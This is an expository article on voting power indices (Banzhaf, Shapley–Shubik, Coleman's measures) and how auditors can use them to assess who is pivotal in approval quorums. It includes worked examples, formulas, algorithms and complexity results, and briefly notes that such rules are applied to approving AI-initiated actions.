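# Power indices for measuring how pivotal each approver is in a quorum

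## What it means for an approver to be pivotal

A power index measures how often one voter's decision settles the outcome under a given voting rule. Game theorists, lawyers and political scientists developed these indices for legislatures, councils and shareholder meetings, where members often hold different numbers of votes and a member's power can differ sharply from their share of the votes. The same reasoning applies to any group that must approve an action before it can go ahead. An approver is a person, office or system whose yes counts towards authorising an action.

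Votes and power can part with only two approvers. In an example from Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, A has 2 votes and B has 4. Everything then depends on the quota, which is the number of votes, or weight of votes, that a proposal needs to pass. At a quota of 3, B decides alone: B's 4 votes are enough to pass a proposal, and A's 2 votes can neither pass one nor stop one. At a quota of 5, neither can get there without the other, so each can block and the two have equal power. B holds two thirds of the votes in both cases. (At a quota of 2, either could pass a proposal alone and neither could stop the other.)

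A small increase in the quota can leave a voter with no influence. *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies* (Leech, 2010) gives the example of three voters with 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes. If a decision needs 51 percent, any two of them can carry it, so the voter with 2 percent has as much influence as each of the others. If it needs 52 percent, the two large voters must both support it, and the small one has no influence.

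### The terms

A coalition is a set of approvers who all vote yes, whether or not they agreed to do so. Two reviewers who approve the same request without ever speaking to each other form a coalition. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid the word because it suggests an alliance. A coalition is winning if its votes meet the quota and losing if they do not. With A and B at a quota of 5, the pair is winning and either one alone is losing.

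The remaining terms are easier to see on a slightly larger panel. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 8*, uses five members with 7, 4, 3, 3 and 1 votes and a quota of 10. A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that loses if any one member leaves. This panel has four. The approver with 7 votes can win with the approver who has 4 or with either of the two who have 3, and the approver with 4 votes can win with both of those who have 3. If the approver with 1 vote joins any of these coalitions, it still wins but is no longer minimal, because it doesn't need that vote to reach the quota.

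An approver is pivotal when their vote decides the outcome, given how the others vote. Suppose the approver with 7 votes says yes and both approvers with 3 votes say no. The approver with 4 votes is then pivotal, because a yes brings the total to at least 11 and a no leaves it at 8 or less. If one of the approvers with 3 votes changes to yes, the total reaches 10 without the approver with 4 votes, who is no longer pivotal. Whether an approver is pivotal therefore depends on the situation, and a power index adds up the situations in which they are.

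Other writers use "decisive", "critical" or "swing" for the same idea. In the glossary of Macmillan's *Review Vocabulary*, "pivotal" applies only to the voter who first brings the total up to the quota when voters join one after another in some order.

A null player, which many textbooks call a "dummy", is an approver who is never pivotal. On the five-member panel, this is the approver with 1 vote. That vote could matter only if the others' yes votes came to exactly 9, and no combination of 7, 4, 3 and 3 adds up to 9. Airiau points out that the approver with 4 votes on the same panel has no more influence than the approvers with 3, since each of the three can replace either of the others in every winning combination.

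A veto player is an approver whose yes is required for anything to pass. The panel has none at a quota of 10. If the quota rises to 12, the approver with 7 votes becomes a veto player, because the other four hold only 11 votes between them. The approver with 1 vote, a null player at the lower quota, can now be pivotal, because 7, 4 and 1 add up to exactly 12. Both changes are hard to guess from the list of votes.

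A dictator is an approver whose vote completely determines the outcome, as B's does at a quota of 3. The teaching notes *Cooperative Games* use a looser definition, under which anyone who can pass a proposal alone is a dictator, so a panel can have more than one. Felsenthal and Machover's definition, under which a proposal passes exactly when the dictator approves it, allows only one. The stricter definition is more useful for approvals, because someone who can authorise a payment but cannot stop a colleague from authorising it does not control payments. A veto player, conversely, can block any proposal but may be unable to pass one alone.

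Many approval panels give everyone one vote. A k-of-n rule accepts any k approvals from n equal approvers. Under a 2-of-3 rule, each approver is pivotal exactly when the other two disagree. Under a 3-of-3 rule, each is a veto player and is pivotal only when the other two both approve. The three approvers have equal power under both rules, but each is pivotal less often under the 3-of-3 rule if the others are independently as likely to refuse as to approve.

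### Two meanings of "quorum"

People use "quorum" for two requirements. In the rules of clubs, company boards and parliaments, it usually means that enough members must be present. In software that protects cryptographic keys or releases payments, it usually means that enough authorised people must approve. The quota is the number of approvals required, and the attendance quorum is the minimum number of people who must take part for a vote to be valid.

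A panel can have a quota without an attendance quorum. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three approvals authorise the action however many approvers attend, so an absent approver has the same effect as one who refuses.

With an attendance quorum, the quorum and the number of votes needed for approval can interact. Take a committee of seven that needs four members present and decides by a majority of those who attend. If all seven come, approval takes four votes. If only four come, it takes three, so three people can authorise something they could not have authorised at a full meeting. If the fourth person there is opposed, they would lose three to one by voting no, but they can prevent a valid vote by leaving, because only three members would remain. A description of this committee that records only "quorum: 4" omits the majority rule that decides its votes.

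### What the inventors of the indices wanted to measure

The worry that power may not match votes is older than the mathematics for measuring it. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that the large states' representatives would vote together and so hold more than their fair share of power in the House of Representatives. In a pamphlet the next year, he made a rough attempt to measure that power. He was right that power is not generally proportional to votes, though Felsenthal and Machover calculate that it would have been almost exactly proportional in his own example.

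Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, gave the first systematic treatment in 1946. The United Nations was new, and he wanted to know how many votes large and small nations ought to have in a world assembly. He reasoned that a powerful voter is on the winning side more often than a weak one. But even a null player is on the winning side half the time if everyone votes at random, so Penrose measured how far a voter's chance of winning exceeds one half. He saw that this excess depends directly on the chance that the voter is pivotal. He also argued that a nation's power in the assembly should grow with the square root of its number of voters, which gives large nations more power than small ones, but much less than in proportion to their populations. Mainstream writers on voting power hardly mentioned him until the late 1990s.

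Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik approached the question through game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Writing with the designers of legislatures in mind, they warned in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) that the structure of a voting system can hide a bias its designers neither suspected nor intended. If voters join a coalition one at a time, a voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which that voter's arrival completes a winning coalition. A and B can join in two orderings. At a quota of 5, whoever joins last completes the coalition, so each scores one half. At a quota of 3, B completes it in both orderings, so B scores 1 and A scores 0.

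On Felsenthal and Machover's reading, this index measures power as a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. That idea of power suits a fight over the spoils of office better than a vote on whether to do something.

In 1965, the American lawyer John Banzhaf asked whether giving a legislator extra votes also gave that legislator extra power. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1962 and 1964 that each person's vote should, as far as possible, be worth as much as anyone else's, and some local governments, including Nassau County in New York, gave representatives of larger districts more votes. Banzhaf went through the possible combinations of yes and no votes and counted those in which a legislator could change the result by changing sides. The Banzhaf measure turns that count into the probability that a voter is pivotal when every other voter is equally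 likely to vote yes or no. Banzhaf arrived at this idea without knowing that Penrose had already had it. The Banzhaf index is the same measure rescaled so that all the voters' values add up to 1, a step that Felsenthal and Machover credit to Banzhaf's followers.

The American sociologist James Coleman objected to the picture of winners dividing a prize. He wrote that the usual question in a collective body is "whether or not a given course of action will be taken". In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, which appeared in 1968 and reached a wider readership in 1971, Coleman separated a member's power to start an action from the power to prevent one, and added a measure of the whole body's power to act. He found that the United Nations Security Council's original rules had nearly immobilised it and that enlarging it made matters worse.

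An approval panel also faces Coleman's question. When three managers decide whether to delete a database, the two who say yes have no prize to share, and the result affects everyone. The Shapley–Shubik index can still be useful for such a panel because other arguments support it, but the division of spoils cannot be the reason for using it.

### Why an auditor would want such a number

An auditor who reviews an approval process usually starts from a list of names and a threshold, which can make control look more widely shared than it is. In Leech's figures for Conder Group, a company on the London Stock Exchange, the largest shareholder had 35 percent of the votes but 92 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index. The next largest had 12.5 percent of the votes and about 0.3 percent of the power. Leech could observe only the 18 largest holdings and made an assumption about the rest. The results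 also depend heavily on the choice of index. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same two shareholders about 51 and 9 percent of the power, which still puts the largest shareholder well above its share of the votes.

The gap does not always appear. At Aurora, another company in Leech's study, nobody held as much as 3 percent, and the shares of power on both indices were close to the shares of votes. Calculating the indices is safer than relying on a rough rule, such as suspecting a gap on panels with one or two heavy members, because the five-member example shows that intuition can easily fail even on small panels, and the calculation is easy when there are few approvers.

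The auditor can also find people whose approval can never change the result. Luxembourg, for example, had such a vote in the early Council of Ministers of the European Communities. An approver in that position may read every request carefully and still provide no check. This can happen even when everyone has an equal vote. Suppose that two of the three approvers under a 2-of-3 rule always vote the same way, perhaps because one follows the other. They form a bloc, which an analyst should treat as a single voter. That voter is a dictator, and the third approver is a null player.

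Without knowledge of such habits, an index describes only the power that approvers have under the rule. Felsenthal and Machover compare this with equality before the law, which is real and valuable but does not make people equally successful in court. Two approvers with the same score may differ greatly in seniority, persuasiveness or how much they care about a given request. Coleman, too, thought that his analysis could help predict how people behave but was not a sufficient basis for such predictions. This limits what an auditor can learn from an index, but it is also convenient, because the rule is usually written down and the auditor can examine it before anyone votes.

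People now use the same kinds of rules to approve AI-initiated actions. An AI-initiated action is one that an AI system proposes and that needs approval before anyone carries it out, such as a payment or a change to a company's software. The rule may require approval from one person, from any two of three, or from a panel on which one office has a veto. A record with three approvers' names on it does not show whether all three had a say, so the auditor has to work that out from the rule and from what is known about who follows whom.

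## Writing down the approval rule and calculating the two indices

Calculating power requires first restating the written rule so that it specifies, for every possible set of yes votes, whether the action goes ahead. Game theorists call the result a simple game. It consists of a list of the approvers and a list of the winning coalitions, which are the sets of approvers whose yes votes are enough for the action to go ahead.

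On a panel that counts votes, the weights and the quota determine which coalitions win. Suppose four approvers, A, B, C and D, have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and the panel's charter requires "at least 60 percent of the votes". The quota is then 6 of the 10 votes, and the rule is usually written [6; 4, 3, 2, 1]. If the charter requires "more than 60 percent", the quota is 7. Most researchers count a coalition as winning if it exactly meets the quota, but *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, by de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, requires it to exceed the quota, on the grounds that this seems more common in practice. Software may follow either convention, so it is worth checking which one a program uses.

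### Listing the minimal winning coalitions

At a quota of 6, A can win with B (7 votes) or with C (6 votes), and B, C and D can win without A (6 votes). The minimal winning coalitions are therefore AB, AC and BCD, and every other winning coalition adds members to one of these. At a quota of 7, AC and BCD each fall one vote short. Adding D to AC produces a minimal winning coalition, ACD. Adding A to BCD also produces a winning coalition, but it isn't minimal because it contains AB. The minimal winning coalitions are now AB and ACD, and A is a veto player because it belongs to both.

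This step is worth doing by hand even if a computer does the rest. The people who run a panel may not know how much power 2 votes give an approver, but they can usually say whether A and C together are supposed to be able to approve something without anyone else.

Different weights can produce the same list. If A, B, C and D had 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes and the quota were 5, the minimal winning coalitions would again be AB and ACD. C and D therefore have equal standing under the original rule at a quota of 7, although C has twice as many votes. Matsui and Matsui's *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* gives a more extreme case. Four approvers have 10 votes each, a fifth has 1, and the quota is 21. Any three of the five can win and no two can, so the rule is equivalent to 3-of-5. If one of the approvers with 10 votes leaves and the quota drops to 16,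 the approver with 1 vote becomes a null player.

According to the survey, a weighted rule is equivalent to a k-of-n rule if the k lightest approvers can reach the quota together and the k − 1 heaviest cannot. The five-member case meets this test with k = 3, since the three lightest members have 21 votes and the two heaviest have 20.

### Adding conditions such as a required role

Many written rules require more than a number of votes. Suppose D is the security officer, and the charter requires 6 votes and the security officer's approval. The analyst adds D to each of the old minimal winning coalitions that lacks D, then removes any that are no longer minimal. AB becomes ABD, AC becomes ACD, and BCD stays the same. Approval now requires D and any two of the others. D therefore has a veto despite having the fewest votes, and A has no more power than C, even though A has 4 votes and C has 2.

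A single set of weights can express this rule if D gets 2 votes, everyone else gets 1, and the quota is 4. But no single set of weights can express the rule for a panel of two engineers and two lawyers that needs a yes from each profession. An engineer and a lawyer can win, and so can the other engineer and the other lawyer. Each pair must meet the quota, so the four approvers' votes must add up to at least twice the quota. But the two engineers lose on their own, and so do the two lawyers, so the same four approvers' votes must also add up to less than twice the quota, which is a contradiction.

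The solution is to write the rule as several weighted rules joined by AND or OR, as Bhattacherjee, Chakravarty and Sarkar (2025) describe in *A general model for multi-parameter weighted voting games*. With AND, a coalition must win under every rule, and with OR, it needs to win under only one. The rule for the engineers and lawyers becomes "at least one engineer" AND "at least one lawyer". Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, write the EU Council's rule as two conditions joined by AND, with a third joined by OR. In principle AND alone is always enough, but Bhattacherjee and colleagues point out that the number of conditions can then grow exponentially with the number of voters.

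The analyst should also check that an extra yes vote can never turn an approval into a refusal. The usual formulas depend on this condition, and a charter that violates it probably contains a drafting mistake.

### Counting who is pivotal

After listing the winning coalitions, the analyst removes one member at a time from each and notes whose departure makes the coalition lose. The results for A, B, C and D are as follows.

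| Coalition | Votes | Pivotal at quota 6 | Pivotal at quota 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 7 | A, B | A, B |
| AC | 6 | A, C | (loses) |
| ABC | 9 | A | A, B |
| ABD | 8 | A, B | A, B |
| ACD | 7 | A, C | A, C, D |
| BCD | 6 | B, C, D | (loses) |
| ABCD | 10 | nobody | A |

At a quota of 6, the counts for A, B, C and D are 5, 3, 3 and 1. B has 3 votes and C has 2, but their counts are equal because either is enough to win with A, and both are needed to win without A. Raising the quota to 7 reduces C's count to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

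A's count stays at 5 even though A has gained a veto. A is no longer pivotal in AC, which now loses, but becomes pivotal in ABCD because B, C and D can no longer win without A.

### The Banzhaf formula

Write n for the number of approvers and cᵢ for the number of winning coalitions in which approver i is pivotal. Then:

Banzhaf measure of i = cᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Banzhaf index of i = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

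The other approvers can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. With four approvers that is 8, so at a quota of 7 A is pivotal with probability 5/8, B with probability 3/8, and C and D with probability 1/8 each. These probabilities add up to more than 1 (1.25) because several approvers can be pivotal in the same vote. If A, C and D say yes and B says no, for example, any one of the three could reverse the result. Dividing each count by the total of 10 gives the Banzhaf index: 50 percent for A, 30 for B, and 10 each for C and D.

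The rescaled figures can mislead anyone who compares two rules. When the quota rises from 6 to 7, D's index goes from 8.3 to 10 percent and A's from 41.7 to 50 percent, but neither is pivotal more often, and their shares rise only because C is pivotal less often. An auditor who wants to know whether a new quota gives someone more influence should check the measure as well as the index.

For a k-of-n rule, the analyst doesn't have to list the coalitions. An approver is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the others approve, so the analyst counts the ways of choosing k − 1 people from the other n − 1 and divides by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this is 6 out of 16, so each approver has a 0.375 probability of being pivotal. Each approver's index is one fifth because all five have equal power.

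Names and divisors vary between authors, so a published value can be hard to interpret without its definition. Matsui and Matsui's survey uses "Banzhaf index" for the unscaled measure. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) also uses that name for an unscaled figure but divides by 2ⁿ, which makes every value half as large as in the survey. If a list of values doesn't add up to 1, it isn't the rescaled index.

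### The Shapley–Shubik formula

This index counts orderings in which approvers join one at a time. There is no need to write the orderings out, because the analyst can group them by who has already joined when approver i arrives. Let S be a losing coalition of other approvers that wins once i joins, and let s be the number of its members. Then:

Shapley–Shubik index of i = the sum, over all such coalitions S, of s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!

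The exclamation mark means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to the number before it, so 4! is 24, and 0! is 1 by convention. The members of S can arrive before i in s! orders, the remaining approvers can arrive after i in (n − s − 1)! orders, and all n approvers can arrive in n! orders.

With four approvers, S counts for 2/24 if it has one or two members and 6/24 if it has three or none. At a quota of 7, A turns B, BC, BD and CD into winning coalitions, which count for 2/24 each, and also BCD, which counts for 6/24. A's total is 14/24, or 58.3 percent. B does the same for A, AC and AD, which gives it 6/24, or 25 percent. C has only AD and D has only AC, so each gets 2/24, or 8.3 percent. C's 2/24 comes from the orderings A, D, C, B and D, A, C, B.

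These values always add up to 1, since exactly one approver completes the winning coalition in each ordering.

| Approver | Share of votes | Both indices, quota 6 | Banzhaf index, quota 7 | Shapley–Shubik index, quota 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 41.7% | 50% | 58.3% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 10% | 8.3% |
| D | 10% | 8.3% | 10% | 8.3% |

### Why the two indices differ

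Both indices use the same pivotal positions and differ only in how much weight they give each one. The Banzhaf measure gives every coalition of the other approvers the same probability, while the Shapley–Shubik index, as de Raaij and colleagues explain, gives every coalition size the same probability.

The other three approvers can form one coalition with no members, three with one member, three with two and one with three. The Banzhaf measure gives each of these eight coalitions a probability of 1/8. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each of the four sizes a probability of 1/4, divided equally among the coalitions of that size. The empty coalition and the three-member coalition therefore have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each.

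At a quota of 6, every pivotal position involves one or two other approvers who say yes. Each index weights these positions equally, so the two indices agree. At a quota of 7, A is also pivotal when all three others say yes. The Shapley–Shubik index gives that position three times the weight of any other, so A's share is 58.3 percent, compared with 50 percent on the Banzhaf index, and everyone else's share is lower. Veto players are pivotal whenever all the others approve, so they often score higher on the Shapley–Shubik index than on the Banzhaf index.

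The two indices' weights differ much more on larger panels. For one approver out of 20, the Shapley–Shubik index gives a weight of 1/20 to the case where all 19 others approve, but only about 1/1,850,000 to any particular coalition of nine others. The Banzhaf measure gives each of these cases a weight of 1/524,288. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, describes Coleman's objection that very small and very large coalitions dominate the Shapley–Shubik index, although a coalition's size might seem irrelevant to whether a member can change the result. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

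### Larger panels

Going through every coalition, as in the table above, is called enumeration. A panel of 20 has 2²⁰ coalitions, or about a million, which an ordinary laptop can check in seconds. Each extra approver doubles the number, so a panel of 30 has about a billion.

The Shapley–Shubik index is faster to calculate by summing over coalitions than by going through every ordering. *Approximating power indices* (Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues, 2009) reports that an exact calculation for 13 players took about an hour on a standard PC. Thirteen players have more than 6 billion orderings but only 8,192 coalitions, so a program that uses the formula above needs far fewer steps.

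#### Generating functions and dynamic programming

What matters to approver A is the total number of yes votes from the others. Many coalitions can share a total, and a generating function counts them together. It gives each of the other approvers a bracket containing 1 for a no and a power of x for a yes, with the number of votes as the exponent. For A, the brackets belong to B, C and D:

(1 + x³)(1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + 2x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶

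The term 2x³ means that the others can reach 3 votes in two ways, with B alone or with C and D together. At a quota of 7, A is pivotal when the others have between 3 and 6 votes. The coefficients of x³ through x⁶ are 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to the 5 found earlier by hand.

Calculating the Shapley–Shubik index also requires the number of people in each coalition. Kakimura and Terai credit Cantor with the solution of multiplying each yes term by a second variable, y. B's bracket becomes 1 + yx³, and the exponent of y in each term of the product is the number of approvers who said yes.

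A computer can multiply out the brackets by dynamic programming, a technique that builds the answer from smaller results. It starts with a total of 0 votes, which can arise in one way. Adding D makes totals of 0 and 1 possible, and adding C makes 0, 1, 2 and 3 possible. B has 3 votes, so each of these totals can either stay the same or increase by 3. The program stores one number for each total below the quota and never lists the coalitions.

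This makes it practical to calculate the indices for some very large panels. Matsui and Matsui report results for the US Electoral College, treated as 51 voters with a quota of 270. It has more than 51 trillion minimal winning coalitions, yet a program of this kind calculated the indices in a few minutes on a late-1990s workstation.

Later methods are faster still. Older algorithms for the Banzhaf index took a number of steps that grew with n²q, where q is the quota. In *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, Uno (2003) reduced this to nq. For the Electoral College, that cuts about 700,000 basic steps to 14,000, ignoring constant factors. Uno's method for the Shapley–Shubik index grows with n²q. Kakimura and Terai have since reduced the growth to n + q log q for Banzhaf and nq log q for Shapley–Shubik. These gains matter mainly when testing thousands of possible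 rules, rather than checking one panel.

Rules with several conditions need a running total for each condition, so the tables become larger. Bhattacherjee and colleagues give dynamic programming methods for calculating the indices under such rules, counting minimal winning coalitions, and identifying veto players, whom they call "blockers".

#### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no questions that merges branches that continue in the same way. For A, B, C and D at a quota of 7, it begins with A's vote. If A says no, the proposal fails, whatever the others do. If A says yes, the next question is B's vote, and the proposal passes if B says yes. If B says no, it passes only if C and D both say yes. These four questions cover all 16 combinations of votes. A program can count the combinations that lead to approval by working backwards from the end, without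 going through them one by one.

The diagrams suit rules with required roles or several conditions, because the questions need not involve adding up votes. *Power indices of simple games and vector-weighted majority games* (Bolus, 2011) showed how to build them for rules with one or several sets of weights, and Kovács and colleagues applied power-bdd, a Python package that implements Bolus's method, to the EU Council. A diagram can grow exponentially under an awkward rule, but its size has a limit for weighted rules. *Problem Solving on Simple Games via Bdds* mentions a diagram for the 186 members of the International Monetary Fund with about 16 million nodes, or branching points.

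#### Random sampling

Sampling works for any rule, as long as a program can check whether a given coalition wins. To estimate an approver's Banzhaf measure, the program repeatedly tosses a fair coin for each of the other approvers to form a coalition, then checks whether the approver in question is pivotal. The estimate is the share of draws in which the approver is pivotal. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the program draws random orderings instead. According to Matsui and Matsui, Mann and Shapley applied sampling to the Electoral College in 1960.

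Bachrach and colleagues worked out how many draws are enough. Let ε be the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The number of draws m should satisfy:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives 18,445 draws. The number of approvers does not appear in the formula, so the estimate for any one approver takes the same number of draws on a panel of 30 as on a panel of 3,000. To be 95 percent confident about all n approvers at once, the analyst replaces δ with δ/n, which for 20 approvers requires 33,424 draws for each.

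The bound on the number of draws is cautious. In tests on randomly generated games with 10 to 13 players, Bachrach and colleagues found that about a quarter of the prescribed draws usually gave the requested accuracy. But sampling has little point on panels that small. Even with 15 approvers, the 14 besides the one being measured can vote in only 16,384 ways, fewer than the 18,445 draws the bound prescribes for an estimate.

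An error of 0.01 can also be too large. Suppose 20 approvers must all agree. Each is pivotal only if the other 19 say yes, which has a 1 in 524,288 chance of happening in a random vote. A sample of 18,445 draws would most likely contain no such case, so the estimate for every approver would be 0. That is well within 0.01 of the true value, but it makes everyone look like a null player when everyone has a veto. The analyst also cannot rescale the zeros into an index. Random orderings avoid this problem because each approver comes last in one out of 20 orderings. Under either index, sampling cannot prove that someone is a null player.

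### How hard the problem is in theory

No known method is fast for every weighted rule. *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* (Matsui and Matsui, 1998; journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science*, 2001) proves that even deciding whether the voter with the fewest votes has any power is NP-complete. A method that answered this question quickly in every case would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

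The proof uses the puzzle of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the list 5, 4, 3 and 2, which adds up to 14, four approvers have 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes, a fifth has 1 vote, and the quota is 8. The fifth approver is pivotal only if the others' yes votes come to exactly 7, which is half of 14. This can happen, since 5 and 2 make 7. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether the fifth approver had power could therefore solve the puzzle quickly for any list. Matsui and Matsui use a similar construction to show that it is just as hard to tell whether the two heaviest voters differ in power.

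Calculating the indices means counting all the pivotal positions, which is harder than finding one. The problem is #P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Kakimura and Terai add that no fast method can always approximate the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. This doesn't contradict the sampling bound, because the bound limits only absolute error. An estimate of 0.005 for a true value of 0.00001 satisfies the bound but is 500 times too large.

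These results describe how the work can grow as rules become larger, but a small panel needs little computation. With 20 approvers, there are only about a million coalitions to check, whatever the weights. On larger panels, dynamic programming is still fast if the votes are whole numbers of moderate size, because its tables are no longer than the quota. The computation is hard only when a rule has both many approvers and vote totals with a great many digits, and few real approval rules are likely to have both.

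## Choosing the measure that fits the question

The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices can stay the same even when an approval rule changes substantially. Suppose a company with five equal approvers replaces a 3-of-5 rule with a 5-of-5 rule. Every approver gains a veto, yet each scores 20 percent on both indices before and after the change. The scores on each index add up to 1 and equal approvers get equal scores, so each of n equal approvers scores 1/n at every quota.

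The unscaled Banzhaf measure does change, but it falls, from 0.375 to 0.0625, which may surprise the auditor. It falls because the other four approvers rarely all say yes in a random vote. The measure is also 0.0625 under a 1-of-5 rule, where nobody has a veto and anyone can authorise anything alone, so an auditor needs a different measure to tell the strictest rule from the loosest.

### Power to prevent and power to initiate

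Coleman's measures separate the two kinds of power. They use cᵢ, the number of winning coalitions in which approver i is pivotal, and w, the total number of winning coalitions. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, gives the formulas:

Power of the body to act = w / 2ⁿ

Preventive power of i = cᵢ / w

Power to initiate of i = cᵢ / (2ⁿ − w)

The power of the body to act is the probability that a proposal passes if each approver is equally likely to vote yes or no. Preventive power is the share of winning coalitions that approver i could defeat by leaving. The power to initiate is the share of losing coalitions that would win if i joined. Coleman uses "initiate" to mean supplying the last yes that a request needs, not making the proposal.

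For a panel of five equal approvers, the measures are as follows.

| Rule | Body's power to act | Banzhaf measure | Preventive power | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.969 | 0.0625 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.813 | 0.25 | 0.154 | 0.667 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.154 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.032 |

Game theorists often exclude rules like 1-of-5 by requiring a quota above half the votes, since two separate groups cannot both win the same prize. Leech considers this just a bad habit and repeats Coleman's example of a fire alarm, which any one person can set off. Each person then has complete power to initiate and almost no power to prevent. Farmers along a stream are in the same position if any of them can pollute it alone, while stopping the pollution would probably take a majority vote. For approvals, a 1-of-5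 rule makes more sense for an emergency shutdown than for a payment.

The measures also explain why raising the quota from 6 to 7 in the previous section's four-person panel gave A a veto but left A's Banzhaf measure at 5/8. A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. At a quota of 7, five of the 16 combinations of votes lead to approval. A can defeat all five winning coalitions, B three, and C and D one each.

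| Approver | Preventive power, quota 6 | Preventive power, quota 7 | Power to initiate, quota 6 | Power to initiate, quota 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

A becomes better at stopping proposals and worse at getting them through. These changes cancel out in the Banzhaf measure, which is the harmonic mean of preventive power and the power to initiate (twice their product divided by their sum). The Banzhaf measure also equals twice the preventive power times the body's power to act. When exactly half of all combinations lead to approval, as under the 3-of-5 rule, an approver's preventive power, power to initiate and Banzhaf measure are equal.

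Researchers neglected Coleman's measures for a long time, partly because both of the individual measures become the Banzhaf index when rescaled to add up to 1. Many concluded that the measures contained nothing new. But rescaling removes what is new, for the same reason that it hides the difference between a 3-of-5 and a 5-of-5 quorum.

### Influence or a prize

Felsenthal and Machover call a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes "I-power" and a voter's expected share of a prize "P-power". Under I-power, voters judge each proposal on its merits, and those who agree may vote the same way without arranging it. Under P-power, voters bargain over who will join the winning side and on what terms, so they must be able to hold each other to a deal. A secret ballot prevents such enforcement, because nobody can check whether a partner voted as promised. P-power is also purely relative,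 because voting rules can change how a fixed prize is divided but not its size.

Approval panels rarely have a prize to share, but some involve bargaining. Suppose three department heads must agree to release a shared budget, and each can hold out for changes that benefit their own department. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes how the Shapley–Shubik index can apply to such a case. If voters declare their support in order of enthusiasm, the one who completes the winning coalition is its least keen member, so the others have the most reason to offer that voter concessions. Approvers have some of this leverage if they can make their approval conditional on changes, but much less if they can only click "approve" or "reject".

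The nucleolus is an alternative to the Shapley–Shubik index even when members have a prize to divide. It divides the prize so that the largest complaint of any coalition is as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. It matches the shares that members would expect in some bargaining models, and Napel considers it a compelling measure when members vote on how to split a surplus. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can give P-power a consistent mathematical form.

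Turnovec, Mercik and Mazurkiewicz, in *I-Power and P-Power*, reply that the Shapley–Shubik index's origin in game theory doesn't settle what it measures. One can use either index to divide a prize, or read it as the probability of being decisive, with no prize involved. They are right, but the probability model behind the Shapley–Shubik index then has to be believable on its own. Haimanko (2025), in *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, lists several objections to the usual account, in which voters join one by one. Votes may be secret or simultaneous, some voters may never be persuaded, and voters who can see each other's choices have a reason to wait for the decisive moment. Approval software often does record an order, but that order may only reflect when each person was available.

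Influence over a vote can be worth money even when the voters have no prize to share. Felsenthal and Machover imagine an outsider who gains £1 million if a proposal passes and loses £1 million if it fails, and who knows the rule but nothing about the voters. At a quota of 7, the panel of A, B, C and D approves in 5 out of 16 combinations, so the outsider expects to lose £375,000. If the outsider controls A's vote and votes yes, the chance of approval rises to 5/8 and the outsider expects to gain £250,000. Control of A's vote is therefore worth £625,000, which is A's Banzhaf measure multiplied by £1 million. B's vote is worth £375,000, and C's and D's are worth £125,000 each.

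This is useful for thinking about a stolen account or a bribed approver, and it helps explain the low Banzhaf measure under a 5-of-5 rule. To someone who wants to push a request through, one vote is worth £375,000 under a 3-of-5 rule but only £62,500 under a 5-of-5 rule, because the other four approvers must still agree.

### What the axioms commit an auditor to

Mathematicians have also tried to justify the indices with axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. If only one measure meets a set of axioms, anyone who accepts those axioms has to accept the measure.

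According to Napel, the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index share three axioms. Anonymity requires an approver's power to depend on their role under the rule, not their name. The null player axiom requires null players to score zero. The transfer axiom concerns two rules for the same panel. It requires each approver's power under the two rules to add up to the same total as their power when both rules must be satisfied plus their power when either is enough. For example, suppose A decides alone under one rule and B decides alone under the other. A's power is 1 under the first rule and 0 under the second, for a total of 1. If both rules must be satisfied, A and B each have a veto, so A's power is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if either rule is enough, so the total is again 1.

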